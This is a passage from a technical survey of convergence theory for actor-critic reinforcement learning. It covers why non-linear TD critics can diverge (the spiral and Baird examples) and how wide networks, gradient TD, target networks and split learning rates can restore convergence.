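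$$\frac{n_0^{3/4}}{k\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}+n_0^{-1/4}\Big(\log\frac1{\varepsilon_1}\Big)^{1/4}+n_0^{-1/4}$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$. Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are failure probabilities and have nothing to do with accuracy. Take $n_0=10{,}000$ and set both to 0.01. Leaving out constants, the bound is about 1.25 at step 10,000 and 0.35 at step 100,000, and it never falls below about 0.25. Getting below that level requires a larger $n_0$, and because of the fourth root, halving the level takes a sixteenfold increase.

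This stronger conclusion relies on much stronger assumptions. Panda and Bhatnagar assume that $J$ is strongly concave in the actor's parameters, so that it has one maximum and no flat regions. Even the two-action problem violates this assumption, since $J=2+3p$ curves upwards for negative $\theta$. They also limit the sizes of the rewards and score functions relative to the curvature. Their main theorem also has a term for the error of the critic's features, which the simplified bound above omits. With imperfect features, the actor may therefore stay some distance from $\theta^*$ permanently.

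In tests on three standard tasks (balancing a pole, crossing a frozen lake and playing blackjack), the distance between the algorithm's parameters and $\theta^*$ fell steadily. Since $\theta^*$ is unknown for these tasks, it was estimated by averaging the parameters from long runs of the same algorithm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that different runs converge to the same parameters, but it cannot show that those parameters are optimal.

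### Swapping the speeds

In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) reverse the usual arrangement by making the actor the fast learner, so the critic becomes the outer model. They prove that this algorithm converges with lookup tables.

A slow actor with a fast critic imitates policy iteration, a classical method that works out the value of a policy and then improves the policy. The reverse arrangement imitates value iteration. While the critic's values $V$ hardly change, the actor has time to find the actions that look best under them. Substituting those actions into the critic's update gives the outer equation

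$$\dot V(s)=\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]-V(s).$$

The first term on the right is a contraction in the largest error over all states. If two value tables differ by at most 10 in any state and $\gamma=0.9$, their updated versions differ by at most 9. The equation therefore has a single attracting point, the optimal value function. In Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin's experiments, the swapped method performed about as well as the usual one with tables and with linear and non-linear approximators.

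The contraction argument does not carry over to a linear critic, because projection onto features can increase the largest error. Take two states with equal weight and a single feature with values 1 and 2. Projecting the values $(1,1)$ gives $(0.6,1.2)$, so the largest entry grows by a factor of 1.2. Discounting by 0.9 reduces this factor only to 1.08, which is still too large for a contraction. The problem doesn't arise in the usual arrangement, where the critic evaluates one policy at a time, because averaging over that policy's own data shrinks errors in the same norm that the projection uses.

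## Why a non-linear critic can diverge

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves convergence for linear critics and gives an example of a non-linear critic that diverges. The example has three states, no rewards and a critic with a single parameter. The data come from the policy's own long-run distribution, as the linear theorem requires, yet the value estimates grow without bound. Such a critic never settles at a best response, so making it learn faster than the actor does not help.

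### Which steps of the linear proof fail

In the linear proof, the Bellman update brings value estimates closer together, and projecting them onto the span of the features does not move them further apart. The first fact holds for every critic because it depends only on the problem and the data. The second requires the critic's possible estimates to form a flat subspace, which they do when the features are fixed.

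The estimates a non-linear critic can produce form a curved surface, and moving two points to their nearest points on a curved surface can push them further apart. For example, $(0.1,0)$ and $(-0.1,0)$ are 0.2 apart, but their nearest points on the unit circle, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, are 2 apart. A Bellman update that multiplies distances by 0.9 cannot offset a tenfold expansion.

TD learning does not look for the nearest point anyway. If $V_w$ is the critic's estimate and $\eta(s)$ the share of time the policy spends in state $s$, the average update with $\lambda=0$ is

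$$\dot w=\sum_s\eta(s)\,\big[r(s)+\gamma\,(PV_w)(s)-V_w(s)\big]\,\nabla_w V_w(s).$$

The bracketed term is the Bellman error, the gap between the target and the estimate. As Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues describe in *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, the derivatives $\nabla_w V_w$ at each $w$ span a plane tangent to the surface at the current estimate. TD learning stops only where the Bellman error has no component along this plane. The derivatives take the place of the fixed features in a linear critic, but they change whenever $w$ changes.

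The inequality used in the linear proof need not hold for a non-linear critic. In the linear case, the weights move towards $w^*$ on average because the features times $w-w^*$ exactly equal the difference between the value estimates at $w$ and $w^*$. With a non-linear critic, the derivatives of the value estimate times $w-w^*$ only approximate that difference. Far from $w^*$, the approximation can be so poor that the average update points away from the solution.

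TD learning does not, in general, descend a single loss. Its target moves with the estimate, so each step descends a different function, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out. Gradient descent on a non-convex loss may stop at a poor point, but with small enough steps the loss keeps falling, so curvature alone would not cause divergence if TD learning were gradient descent.

*Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) points out that if an update follows the gradient of a loss, the effect of one parameter on the update of a second must equal the effect of the second on the update of the first. TD learning violates this condition even with a lookup table. Suppose state A often leads to B, but B never leads directly to A. Raising B's estimate raises A's target, but raising A's estimate doesn't change B's target.

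The exception is a reversible Markov chain, in which each transition occurs as often as its reverse in the long run. Brandfonbrener and Bruna cite Yann Ollivier's 2018 proof that TD(0) on such a chain is gradient descent for any smooth critic. Most tasks with a direction, such as a game that starts and ends, are not reversible.

### The spiral example

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, the three states form a ring. At each step the process stays where it is with probability ½ and otherwise moves to the next state, so it spends a third of its time in each. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero too. This subsection keeps the original notation, in which $\theta$ is the critic's only parameter and $J(\theta)$ is the vector of its three value estimates.

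The three estimates always add up to zero, so $J$ lies in a plane and can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The Bellman update turns this arrow by 60° and multiplies its length by $\gamma/2$. For example, if $J=(2,-1,-1)$ and $\gamma=0.9$, averaging each estimate with the next one round the ring gives $(0.5,-1,0.5)$, and discounting gives the target $(0.45,-0.9,0.45)$. The target is 0.45 times as long as $J$ and at 60° to it. It is closer to the truth than the estimate is, as the contraction property requires, but it is not on the straight line from the estimate to the truth.

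The critic can only move $J$ along a spiral. Increasing $\theta$ by one unit turns $J$ by $\sqrt3/2\approx0.866$ radians, in the same direction as the Bellman update turns it, and multiplies its length by $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon>0$ is a constant. As $\theta$ goes to $-\infty$, the spiral approaches the origin, where the true values lie, so the critic can approximate them as closely as desired.

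To find which way $\theta$ moves, split everything into a part along $J$ and a part at right angles to it, on the side towards which the Bellman update turns. In units of the length of $J$:

- The Bellman error, $\gamma PJ-J$, has the parts $\tfrac{\gamma}{4}-1$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\gamma$.
- The tangent of the spiral, $dJ/d\theta$, has the parts $\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$.

The average TD update is the inner product of the two, up to a factor of ⅓ for the visiting frequency:

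$$\dot\theta\;\propto\;\|J\|^2\Big(\tfrac38\gamma-\varepsilon\big(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\big)\Big).$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the bracket is $0.3375-0.775\,\varepsilon$, which is positive when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.435. For these values of $\varepsilon$, $\theta$ increases from any starting point and the estimates grow without bound. The table compares two spirals to a linear critic that can only move $J$ along a straight line through the origin.

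| Critic | Tangent along $J$ | Tangent sideways | Inner product with Bellman error (−0.775, 0.390) | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0 | −0.775 | shrink to 0 |
| Spiral, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.866 | −0.050 | shrink to 0 |
| Spiral, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.866 | +0.330 | grow without bound |

The linear critic responds only to the inward part of the error. The tight spiral runs almost at right angles to $J$, so a critic confined to it responds almost only to the sideways part. As the critic follows the target sideways, it also moves outwards along the spiral. The Bellman update then turns the longer arrow by 60° again, so the target stays ahead of the critic. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an inner turn of the spiral passes close to the target, but the critic's update follows the tangent and cannot jump to that turn.

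Smaller steps only slow the divergence, because $\dot\theta$ is positive everywhere. The growth accelerates because $\dot\theta$ is proportional to the squared length of $J$. Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, simulated a shifted version of the example with $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a constant step size, and it diverged.

The same critic would converge if it were trained on the true values. The error would then be $-J$, which points toward the origin, and $\dot\theta$ would be proportional to $-\varepsilon\|J\|^2$. The divergence therefore depends on both the curved critic and targets built from the critic's own estimates.

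Using more observed rewards in each target brings the targets closer to the true values and changes their angle. A target that uses $k$ observed rewards before the critic's estimate applies the turn and the shrinking $k$ times. For $k=2$, the target lies at 120° with length 0.20, and the critic with $\varepsilon=0.01$ still diverges. For $k=3$, it lies at 180°, where it has no sideways part, and the critic converges. In numerical runs, Brandfonbrener and Bruna also found that divergence gave way to convergence at $k=3$.

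### How far the example reaches

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the average update for small $\varepsilon$ and did not give a full proof for the noisy algorithm. They called their critic "somewhat contrived" and presented the example as a reason for caution, not for avoiding non-linear critics altogether. They left open whether neural networks can diverge in this way.

Divergence can also occur with more than three states and with many parameters. Brandfonbrener and Bruna proved that a divergent critic exists for every Markov chain whose tabular TD updates rotate at all on their way to the solution. With $n$ states, such a critic's estimates can move in up to $n-1$ independent directions. They described their construction as somewhat pathological too, but it rules out a convergence proof covering all smooth critics on all such chains.

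They also showed that homogeneous critics cannot diverge like this. A critic is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous. The vector of estimates then always lies in the tangent plane, whereas in the spiral with $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is within one degree of perpendicular to the tangent. For smooth homogeneous critics, the norm of the parameters shrinks whenever the estimates are too large, so the estimates repeatedly return to a norm of at most $\|r\|/(1-\gamma)$.

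With rewards of typical size 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, that bound is 10. It rules out steady growth to infinity but guarantees little about accuracy, since a critic that outputs zero everywhere also satisfies it. The estimates may also exceed the bound between the times when they satisfy it, and the result applies only to the average update in continuous time.

### Baird's counterexample has a different cause

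Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, which is at least as well known, uses a linear critic. The critic is trained on off-policy data, which do not follow the distribution of the policy being evaluated. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that the critic diverges even though its features can represent the true values exactly.

The usual version of Baird's counterexample has six upper states and one lower state, and every reward is zero. The policy under evaluation always moves to the lower state and stays there, but all seven states appear equally often in the training data. The critic estimates the value of the $i$-th upper state as $2w_i+w_8$ and that of the lower state as $w_7+2w_8$, so setting all weights to zero would give the correct values.

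Suppose $w_7=10$, all other weights are 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. Each upper state has an estimate of 3, the lower state has 12, and every target is $0.99\times12=11.88$. The error is +8.88 in each upper state and −0.12 in the lower one. One update from each state changes the shared weight $w_8$ by $6\times8.88-2\times0.12=53.04$ times the step size. This raises each upper estimate by about 89 times the step size and the lower estimate by about 106 times. The target therefore rises faster than the upper estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also attributes the growth to the shared weight.

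Training on data from the evaluated policy would remove the problem, because the process would stay in the lower state, where each update reduces the estimate. A lookup table would also remove it, because it has no shared weights. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, explain why discounted tabular TD is stable even with off-policy data. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that, for reversible chains, TD converges without changes to the features or the sampling if the discount factor stays below a limit, which depends on how far the sampling departs from the policy's own distribution.

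Reversibility alone does not guarantee convergence. The two-state chain in the previous section is reversible, yet its critic diverged at $\gamma=0.9$ when both states were sampled equally. *TD Convergence* (2023) analyses a similar chain and finds that some sampling distribution always restores convergence, though it must give the problematic state less weight as $\gamma$ rises. No such remedy exists for the spiral, which already uses the policy's own distribution.

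Textbooks often group these failures under the "deadly triad" of function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping (building targets from the critic's own estimates). The spiral is on-policy, although *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the 1997 result as a combination of off-policy learning and non-linear approximation. The spiral fits the same book's footnote that two parts of the triad can be enough for divergence. Actor-critic methods that train a neural critic on stored data from earlier policies have all three parts.

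Antrobius and Zhang's own counterexample shows a third kind of failure. In the average-reward setting, an off-policy TD method can diverge even when it stores its values in a table, if it adjusts its estimate of the average reward too fast relative to those values. The method is always stable when the ratio of the average-reward learning rate to the value learning rate is small enough, but stability can disappear and return as the ratio grows.

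### What this does to the actor

The theorem for a fast critic and a slow actor requires each policy to have one critic fixed point, which must move smoothly as the policy changes. The spiral critic has no such fixed point. Whether it converges also depends on the policy's Markov chain. If the process can step forwards or backwards round the ring, the sideways pull is proportional to the difference between the probabilities of the two steps. In Brandfonbrener and Bruna's simulations, adding enough backward movement made the spiral critic converge. An actor that controls this movement could therefore change the policy from one on which the critic converges to one on which it diverges.

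A non-linear critic can also mislead the actor without diverging. Suppose the actor chooses once between two actions that pay 0 and 0.1, and takes the first with probability $p$. The critic has one weight $w$ and estimates the two values as $(\cos w,\sin w)$. These estimates always lie on the unit circle, but the true values $(0, 0.1)$ do not, so the critic cannot estimate both correctly. It minimises the squared error, weighting each action by the probability that the policy takes it. There is no next state, so the only difficulty is the curvature of the set of possible estimates.

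When $p$ is above about 0.52, this critic has two stable fits, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Both are right about the common action and badly wrong about the rare one. When $p$ is between about 0.47 and 0.52, only $(0,1)$ remains, so a critic at $(0,-1)$ must move to the other side of the circle, however slowly the policy changes. Below 0.47 there are again two fits, which at $p=0.4$ are $(0.95,0.3)$ and $(-0.95,0.3)$.

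We now add an actor that starts at $p=0.6$ and moves so slowly that the critic is always at equilibrium. The policy gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two values (first minus second). Training can end in three ways.

| Critic's first fit | What follows | Final $p$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,-1)$ | the critic stays there | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | the first estimate later turns positive | 0.46 | 0.054 |
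| $(0,1)$ | the first estimate later turns negative | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the outcome in the third row is optimal. The starting weight determines whether training ends in the first row or one of the other two, and noise determines which of those two. In the second row, the actor stops changing because the critic's estimate is 0.71 for both actions.

The first row shows how a biased critic can lead the actor to data that never correct the bias. The critic assigns the second action a value of −1, so the actor takes it less and less often. At $p=0.99$ the critic's mean squared error is only 0.012, although it ranks the actions in the wrong order. The other fit, $(0,1)$, ranks them correctly and has an error of 0.008. An engineer who watched the critic's loss would see it fall steadily while the policy got worse. More samples at the same $p$ would not help, because the critic is already at a minimum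 of its loss. Rawat warns more generally that reinforcement-learning algorithms can converge to poor policies without any diagnostic sign.

This critic is also no longer compatible with the actor's score functions, and that compatibility is what made a crude linear critic safe. A non-linear critic's derivatives at its current weights act as its features. At $(0,-1)$ a small change in $w$ alters only the first estimate, so the local feature is $(1,0)$, while the score function at $p=0.6$ is $(0.4,-0.6)$. The true gradient is −0.024, but the critic gives +0.24, which is ten times as large and has the wrong sign. A linear critic with the score function as its only feature would give exactly −0.024.

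A non-linear critic that is compatible at one setting of its weights may not be compatible at the next. At $p=0.6$ this critic's derivative is parallel to the score function only at $w\approx34°$ and at the opposite point of the circle, and the critic does not come to rest at either. A neural critic has many more derivatives, so their span can more easily contain the scores, but nothing in its training ensures that the span continues to contain them.

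A policy that reacts quickly to the critic's estimates can keep even a linear critic from converging. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* studies SARSA(0), a TD method that chooses its actions from the values it is learning. The weights may oscillate forever, but Gordon proved that they end up in a bounded region. The spiral example shows that a non-linear critic can grow without bound even when the policy never changes.

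### How often deep critics diverge

Few studies have measured how often neural critics diverge, and the measurements are not recent. Brandfonbrener and Bruna cite 2019 experiments by Fu and colleagues, who trained neural networks with Q-learning and found that divergence was rare, and rarer still with more expressive networks. Q-learning is off-policy, so these networks could have diverged as in Baird's counterexample as well as in the spiral example. Also in 2019, Agazzi and Lu wrote that deep reinforcement learning often diverges, especially early in training, but they gave no frequencies. Neither report is much evidence about how often today's much larger models diverge.

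The geometry offers a plausible explanation for the finding about expressive networks. If a network's estimates can move in nearly every direction, they can follow the inward part of the error as well as the sideways part, as a table's estimates do. The spiral is the opposite extreme, with only one direction available at each point. This explanation is unproven, because a network with millions of weights may still have far fewer effective directions than the task has states.

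More recently, Rojas and Lee (2026) measured a milder effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*. They compared the usual TD error with the change in the critic's prediction divided by the step size. The two are equal for a tabular critic. For a linear critic that learns from one sample at a time, this scaled change equals the TD error times the squared length of the feature vector, so a vector of length 2 makes the prediction move four times as far as the error indicates.

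Rojas and Lee then trained critics on an inverted pendulum and on the Atari game Breakout, with four runs for each setting. On the pendulum, the gap was larger for a network with two hidden layers than for a linear critic. On Breakout, it was larger for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million. Rojas and Lee attribute the increase to non-linearity. But the pendulum network also learned from batches, which can widen the gap according to their analysis, and the two Breakout networks had the same number of layers.

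Rojas and Lee use "divergence" to mean this gap, not unbounded growth in the weights. The gap shrank in both tasks as training settled. Their result means that the size of the TD error does not reliably show how far a neural critic moves in one update. This matters for the two-time-scale argument because the ratio of the two step sizes is then an unreliable guide to how much faster the critic learns than the actor.

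## What restores convergence for neural-network critics

A neural critic can fail to converge because its features change during training and its TD update does not descend a fixed loss. One remedy is to make the network so wide that its features hardly move. Others are to replace the TD update with one that descends a loss, freeze the targets for many updates at a time, or treat only the last layer as the inner model. Each remedy supplies a condition that the convergence proof for linear critics needs, but the guarantees differ greatly in strength.

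### Very wide networks

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, gave the first finite-time proof that TD learning with a neural critic reaches a global optimum. Their basic critic has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

$$Q_W(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i\max(0,\;W_i\cdot x),$$

where the vector $x$ has length 1 and encodes a state and an action. The signs $b_i=\pm1$ are random and fixed. Training changes only the weight vectors $W_i$, which start at random with a length of about 1. After each update, the algorithm projects the weights back into a ball of radius $R$ around their starting values.

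Suppose $R=1$, the width is 10,000 and all units move equally far. Each $W_i$ then moves by at most 0.01. If $x$ has ten dimensions, such a move can switch only about 2.5% of the units on or off for a given input. The other units' outputs stay linear in the weights. The network's output can still change by 0.5, because about 5,000 units are active and each can contribute 0.0001 to the change. At a width of one million, only 0.25% of the units can switch, but the output can still change by 0.5.

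A wide critic is therefore nearly linear, and its features are the on-off patterns of its units at the start of training. Because these hardly change, the critic cannot wind outwards as the spiral critic does. Cai and colleagues prove that the mean squared gap between the network and its linearised version is at most of order $R^3/\sqrt m$. The inequality that pulls a linear critic towards its fixed point then holds again, apart from an error that shrinks with width. After $T$ noisy updates, the expected squared distance between the critic with averaged weights and the linearised solution is at most

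$$\frac{16(R^2+\sigma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}+O\big(R^3m^{-1/2}+R^{5/2}m^{-1/4}\big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the update. More training reduces only the first term. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$ and $\sigma^2$ left out, that term is $1600/\sqrt T$, which takes 256 million updates to reach 0.1. The slowest width term, without its constant, is 0.1 at a width of 10,000 and 0.01 at a width of 100 million.

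With a small radius $R$, the critic can represent few value functions, and its final distance from the true values can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best fit in the ball. A larger radius requires a much wider network. At $R=10$, the width must be about $10^{14}$ to keep the term that decays most slowly with width at 0.1.

*Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses networks of this kind for both the actor and the critic. Both networks start from the same random weights, so their nearly fixed features almost coincide. This makes the critic approximately compatible with the actor's score functions. After $T$ actor steps, the smallest expected squared gradient is of order $1/\sqrt T$, if the width is at least of order $T^8R^{18}$ and each actor step uses a batch of about $\sqrt T$ samples. Even with $R$ close to 1, 100 actor steps require a width of about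 $10^{16}$, far wider than any existing network.

The critic in this method also needs at least on the order of $m$ TD updates before every actor step, and it restarts from its initial weights each time. The theorem therefore covers a double loop but not two models that learn simultaneously. The proof requires the stated width, but smaller networks may well converge too. With natural-gradient steps, Wang and colleagues prove convergence to a globally optimal policy, again at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Both results assume that the wide-network class contains the true value function of every policy.

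Fu, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy*, update the actor without waiting for the critic to become accurate. In each iteration, the actor changes the policy by a limited amount and the critic applies the Bellman update once. One application can be enough because it shrinks the critic's existing error. If $e$ is the critic's largest error and the actor's step shifts the true values by at most $d$, the critic's next error is at most $\gamma(e+d)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error settles at no more than $9d$, so the critic stays accurate if the policy changes slowly.

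Fu and colleagues prove that the gap to the globally optimal policy shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ iterations, for linear models and for suitably chosen deep networks. With a neural critic, however, applying the Bellman update once means fitting the network to a new set of targets, which takes many gradient steps.

*Convergence of Actor-Critic with Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky, 2023) allows any number of hidden layers. It projects the weights onto a ball around their starting values and shows that the average squared gradient falls to order $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the network width, plus a term for the error of the best critic in the ball. A width of 10,000 makes the first term about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same projection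 to several agents that keep their rewards private and share critic weights with their neighbours.

### The limit of infinite width

Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*, study the limit as the network width $N$ goes to infinity. They divide the sum over hidden units by $N^\beta$, with $\beta$ between ½ and 1. Setting $\beta=½$ gives the scaling used by Cai and colleagues. The theorem does not cover $\beta=1$, where the features can change substantially even in an infinitely wide network.

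The method creates two time scales by keeping the critic's learning rate constant while the actor's falls like $1/(1+t)$, where one unit of $t$ is $N$ updates. In the infinite-width limit, the critic's estimates approach the true values of the current policy, and the policy gradient goes to zero.

The critic's remaining error is of the same order as the exploration rate, the probability of taking a random action. Georgoudios and colleagues reduce that rate like $1/(1+\log^2(1+t))$, which is about 0.045 at $t=100$ and still 0.012 at $t=10{,}000$.

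A finite network differs from the limit in two ways. Its random starting weights cause differences between runs, of size $N^{1/2-\beta}$, and the movement of its features adds a systematic error of size $N^{\beta-1}$. The table gives both for $N=10{,}000$, omitting constant factors.

| $\beta$ | Spread between runs | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.40 |

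The larger of the systematic and random errors is smallest at $\beta=3/4$. But when Georgoudios and colleagues trained networks of width 10,000, with 100 runs for each $\beta$, learning was fastest near $\beta=1$, where the spread was also smallest. They suggest that the systematic error fades quickly during training, leaving mainly random error. Their test problem, a standard forest-management task with three states and two actions, is too small to show whether the result holds in deep reinforcement learning.

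Georgoudios and colleagues let the network's width go to infinity first and the training time afterwards. For a finite network, their bounds hold over a fixed training time, with constants that depend on that time, so they do not show that a given network converges if training continues indefinitely.

### Updates that descend a loss

Maei and colleagues proposed a different remedy in the 2009 paper that described TD learning's tangent plane. They project the Bellman error onto that plane and minimise the squared length of the result, called the projected Bellman error. This is a true loss function, so small enough gradient steps reduce it. For the spiral critic, it is proportional to the squared length of the estimates, so gradient descent moves them inwards.

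As with the squared Bellman error, a single observed transition cannot give an unbiased estimate of the gradient, because the gradient contains products of averages. For example, if two quantities are both 0 or both 2, with equal probability, the product of their averages is 1 but the average of their product is 2. Gradient TD methods therefore learn a second set of weights that predicts the TD error from the critic's features. These weights provide one of the averages, and the current transition provides the other. Learning these weights is a least-squares problem, so they form an inner model with a simple best response.

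Cai and colleagues point out that this method is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, and only in the limit. They also note that practitioners use gradient TD less than ordinary TD, because its extra variable makes training less stable when the critic is a neural network.

A low projected error does not guarantee accurate values. Suppose two equally common states have rewards 0 and 2, the discount factor is 0, and the critic must give both states the same value. Its best estimate is 1, so the Bellman errors are −1 and +1. Because the critic can only raise or lower both values together, these errors cancel in the projection, and the projected error is zero even though each value is wrong by 1. A very wide network avoids most of this problem because its many features leave little of the error outside the projection.

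### Freezing the targets

A target network is a delayed copy of the critic that is used to compute the TD targets. It stays fixed for many updates and is then refreshed with the critic's current weights. Between refreshes, the critic solves an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets, so each TD update is a gradient step on a fixed loss.

This is enough to stabilise Baird's counterexample. With the weights used in the previous section, the lower state has an estimated value of 12 and every target is 11.88. The critic has enough weights to fit all seven targets exactly, so after a full fit every estimate is 11.88 and the next targets are 11.76. Each refresh shrinks the estimates by 1%, and after 100 refreshes they are about 4.4.

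Other linear critics still diverge. The two-state chain has values $w$ and $2w$, and its frozen targets are $1.8w$ and $1.71w$. If the data contain both states equally often, the best fit is

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{1\cdot1.8w+2\cdot1.71w}{1^2+2^2}=1.044\,w,$$

so the estimates grow by 4.4% at each refresh. With the policy's own data, where the second state is ten times as common, the factor is 0.878 and the critic converges. A target network does not rescue a badly curved critic either: with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the spiral critic grows by about 1.2% per refresh if each fit starts from the current weights.

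Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, prove convergence with target networks for linear features. Their main assumption is that the features can represent the Bellman update of any estimate, at least approximately. Baird's critic satisfies this, but the critic in the two-state chain does not, because its two values always have the ratio 1 to 2 and its targets do not. Up to constants, the expected squared error after $T$ target refreshes is at most

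$$\gamma^T+C\,(\epsilon^2+\epsilon_0^2)+\epsilon_0^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of each regression and $\epsilon_0$ is the error in representing the Bellman updates. Each regression takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 refreshes bring the first term below 0.01.

The factor $C$ measures how well the stored data cover the features that matter under the policy being evaluated. With a single feature, $C$ is the feature's mean squared value under that policy divided by its mean squared value in the data. If the feature is active ten times as often under the policy, $C$ is 10, and if it never appears in the data, $C$ is infinite. The data need not cover states and actions whose features the policy does not use.

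Bai and colleagues' critic also takes the policy as an input, so it can estimate the values of a new policy without relearning them from scratch. They collect new data when $C$ becomes too large, and re-evaluate the policy when the actor has moved too far for the critic's gradient to be reliable. They prove that, under these rules, the average squared policy gradient falls to a level set by the critic's error. They built a neural version that performed well at controlling simulated dogs and humanoids, but their convergence proof covers only linear features.

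According to Bai and colleagues, earlier proofs for off-policy methods mostly used gradient TD or related corrections and assumed a fixed policy for collecting data. Practical methods instead use target networks, collect data with a policy that changes with the actor, and sample from a replay buffer.

### A fast last layer and a slow body

A neural network's last layer is usually linear, even when the earlier layers are not. Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026) use this in *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* to split one network into an inner and an outer model. The last layer (the head) is the inner model and learns fast, while all earlier layers (the body) form the outer model and learn slowly. When the body is held fixed, the head is trained on fixed features, so with a squared or logistic loss and a small penalty on the head's weights, its problem is strongly convex and has exactly one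 best response.

Both models minimise the same loss, so this nested problem has the same global optima as ordinary training. But the body can follow a different path to them. Consider the loss

$$f(M,w)=(w-M^2)^2+M^2,$$

with $M$ as the body and $w$ as the head. If $w$ stays at 1, gradient descent moves a small non-zero $M$ away from 0, towards $\pm0.71$. If $w$ is always at its best response, $M^2$, the outer function is $\Phi(M)=M^2$ and descent leads straight to 0. The joint loss is not convex, but the outer function is strongly convex.

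Zeng and colleagues prove two convergence rates for networks of any width and depth whose weights stay in a bounded set. With body steps of order $k^{-3/5}$ and head steps of order $k^{-2/5}$, the squared gradient of a smoothed version of the outer function falls like $k^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is about 0.004 after a million steps, ignoring constants. If the outer function is strongly convex, body steps of order $1/k$ and head steps of order $k^{-2/3}$ make the squared distance from the best body fall like $k^{-2/3}$, which is about 0.0001 after the same number of steps, again ignoring constants.

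The general rate is no better than the $k^{-1/2}$ that the standard analysis gives for ordinary training, which is 0.001 after a million steps. The theorem guarantees faster convergence only when nesting makes the outer function strongly convex, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check for a given network.

They found another possible benefit in a synthetic regression problem with 128 examples, 20 inputs and ten hidden units. During roughly the first 100 iterations, the outer function was more sharply curved than the loss with the head held at its current weights. The body therefore had a stronger gradient to follow, and training with a head five times as fast reduced the loss sooner.

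Zeng and colleagues then compared a fast head and slow body with two uniform settings, one using the body's learning rate for every layer and one using the head's. The body's rate was between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the head's was 3 to 10 times as large.

| Task | Data or games | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Friedman, Boston housing | two layers |
| Classification | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | three layers |
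| Deep Q-learning | Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Q*bert | one convolutional and two fully connected layers |

The split learning rates matched or beat both uniform settings throughout. The lower uniform rate learned too slowly, while the higher one was unstable or ended with worse performance. Since each rate was also tested on its own, the gain does not come simply from a better overall learning rate. However, the experiments do not directly test the theorem, because they used constant step sizes and RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, while the theorem requires shrinking step sizes and plain gradient descent. The classification networks also used ReLU units, although the result for classification requires a smooth activation.

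The theory does not cover the Atari experiments, because Q-learning and ordinary TD do not minimise a loss. To cover critics, Zeng and colleagues apply their method to TDC, a gradient TD algorithm, with the head and auxiliary weights learning faster than the body. They show that the critic converges to a stationary point of the outer function at the rate $k^{-2/5}$, provided the activation is smooth and the body's features stay linearly independent by a fixed margin.

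This guarantee does not imply that the critic is accurate. For any fixed body, the head has a TD fixed point at which the projected Bellman error is zero. If the allowed head weights include that point, the outer function is zero for every body, so every body is a stationary point. In that case, the theorem shows that the critic converges but gives no reason to expect the body to learn features that make the critic's values accurate.

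### Networks that learn features

The wide-network theorems keep the features close to their random starting values. If practical networks succeed because they learn better features, these theorems describe a different kind of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, found that convolutional image classifiers performed worse when forced into the nearly linear regime. Experiments by Georgoudios and colleagues suggest that keeping features nearly fixed also hurts actor-critic methods, since learning was fastest near the scaling at which features can move. Neither study measures how far the features of a large trained critic move, so it remains unclear how much training in deep reinforcement learning differs from the training these theorems describe.

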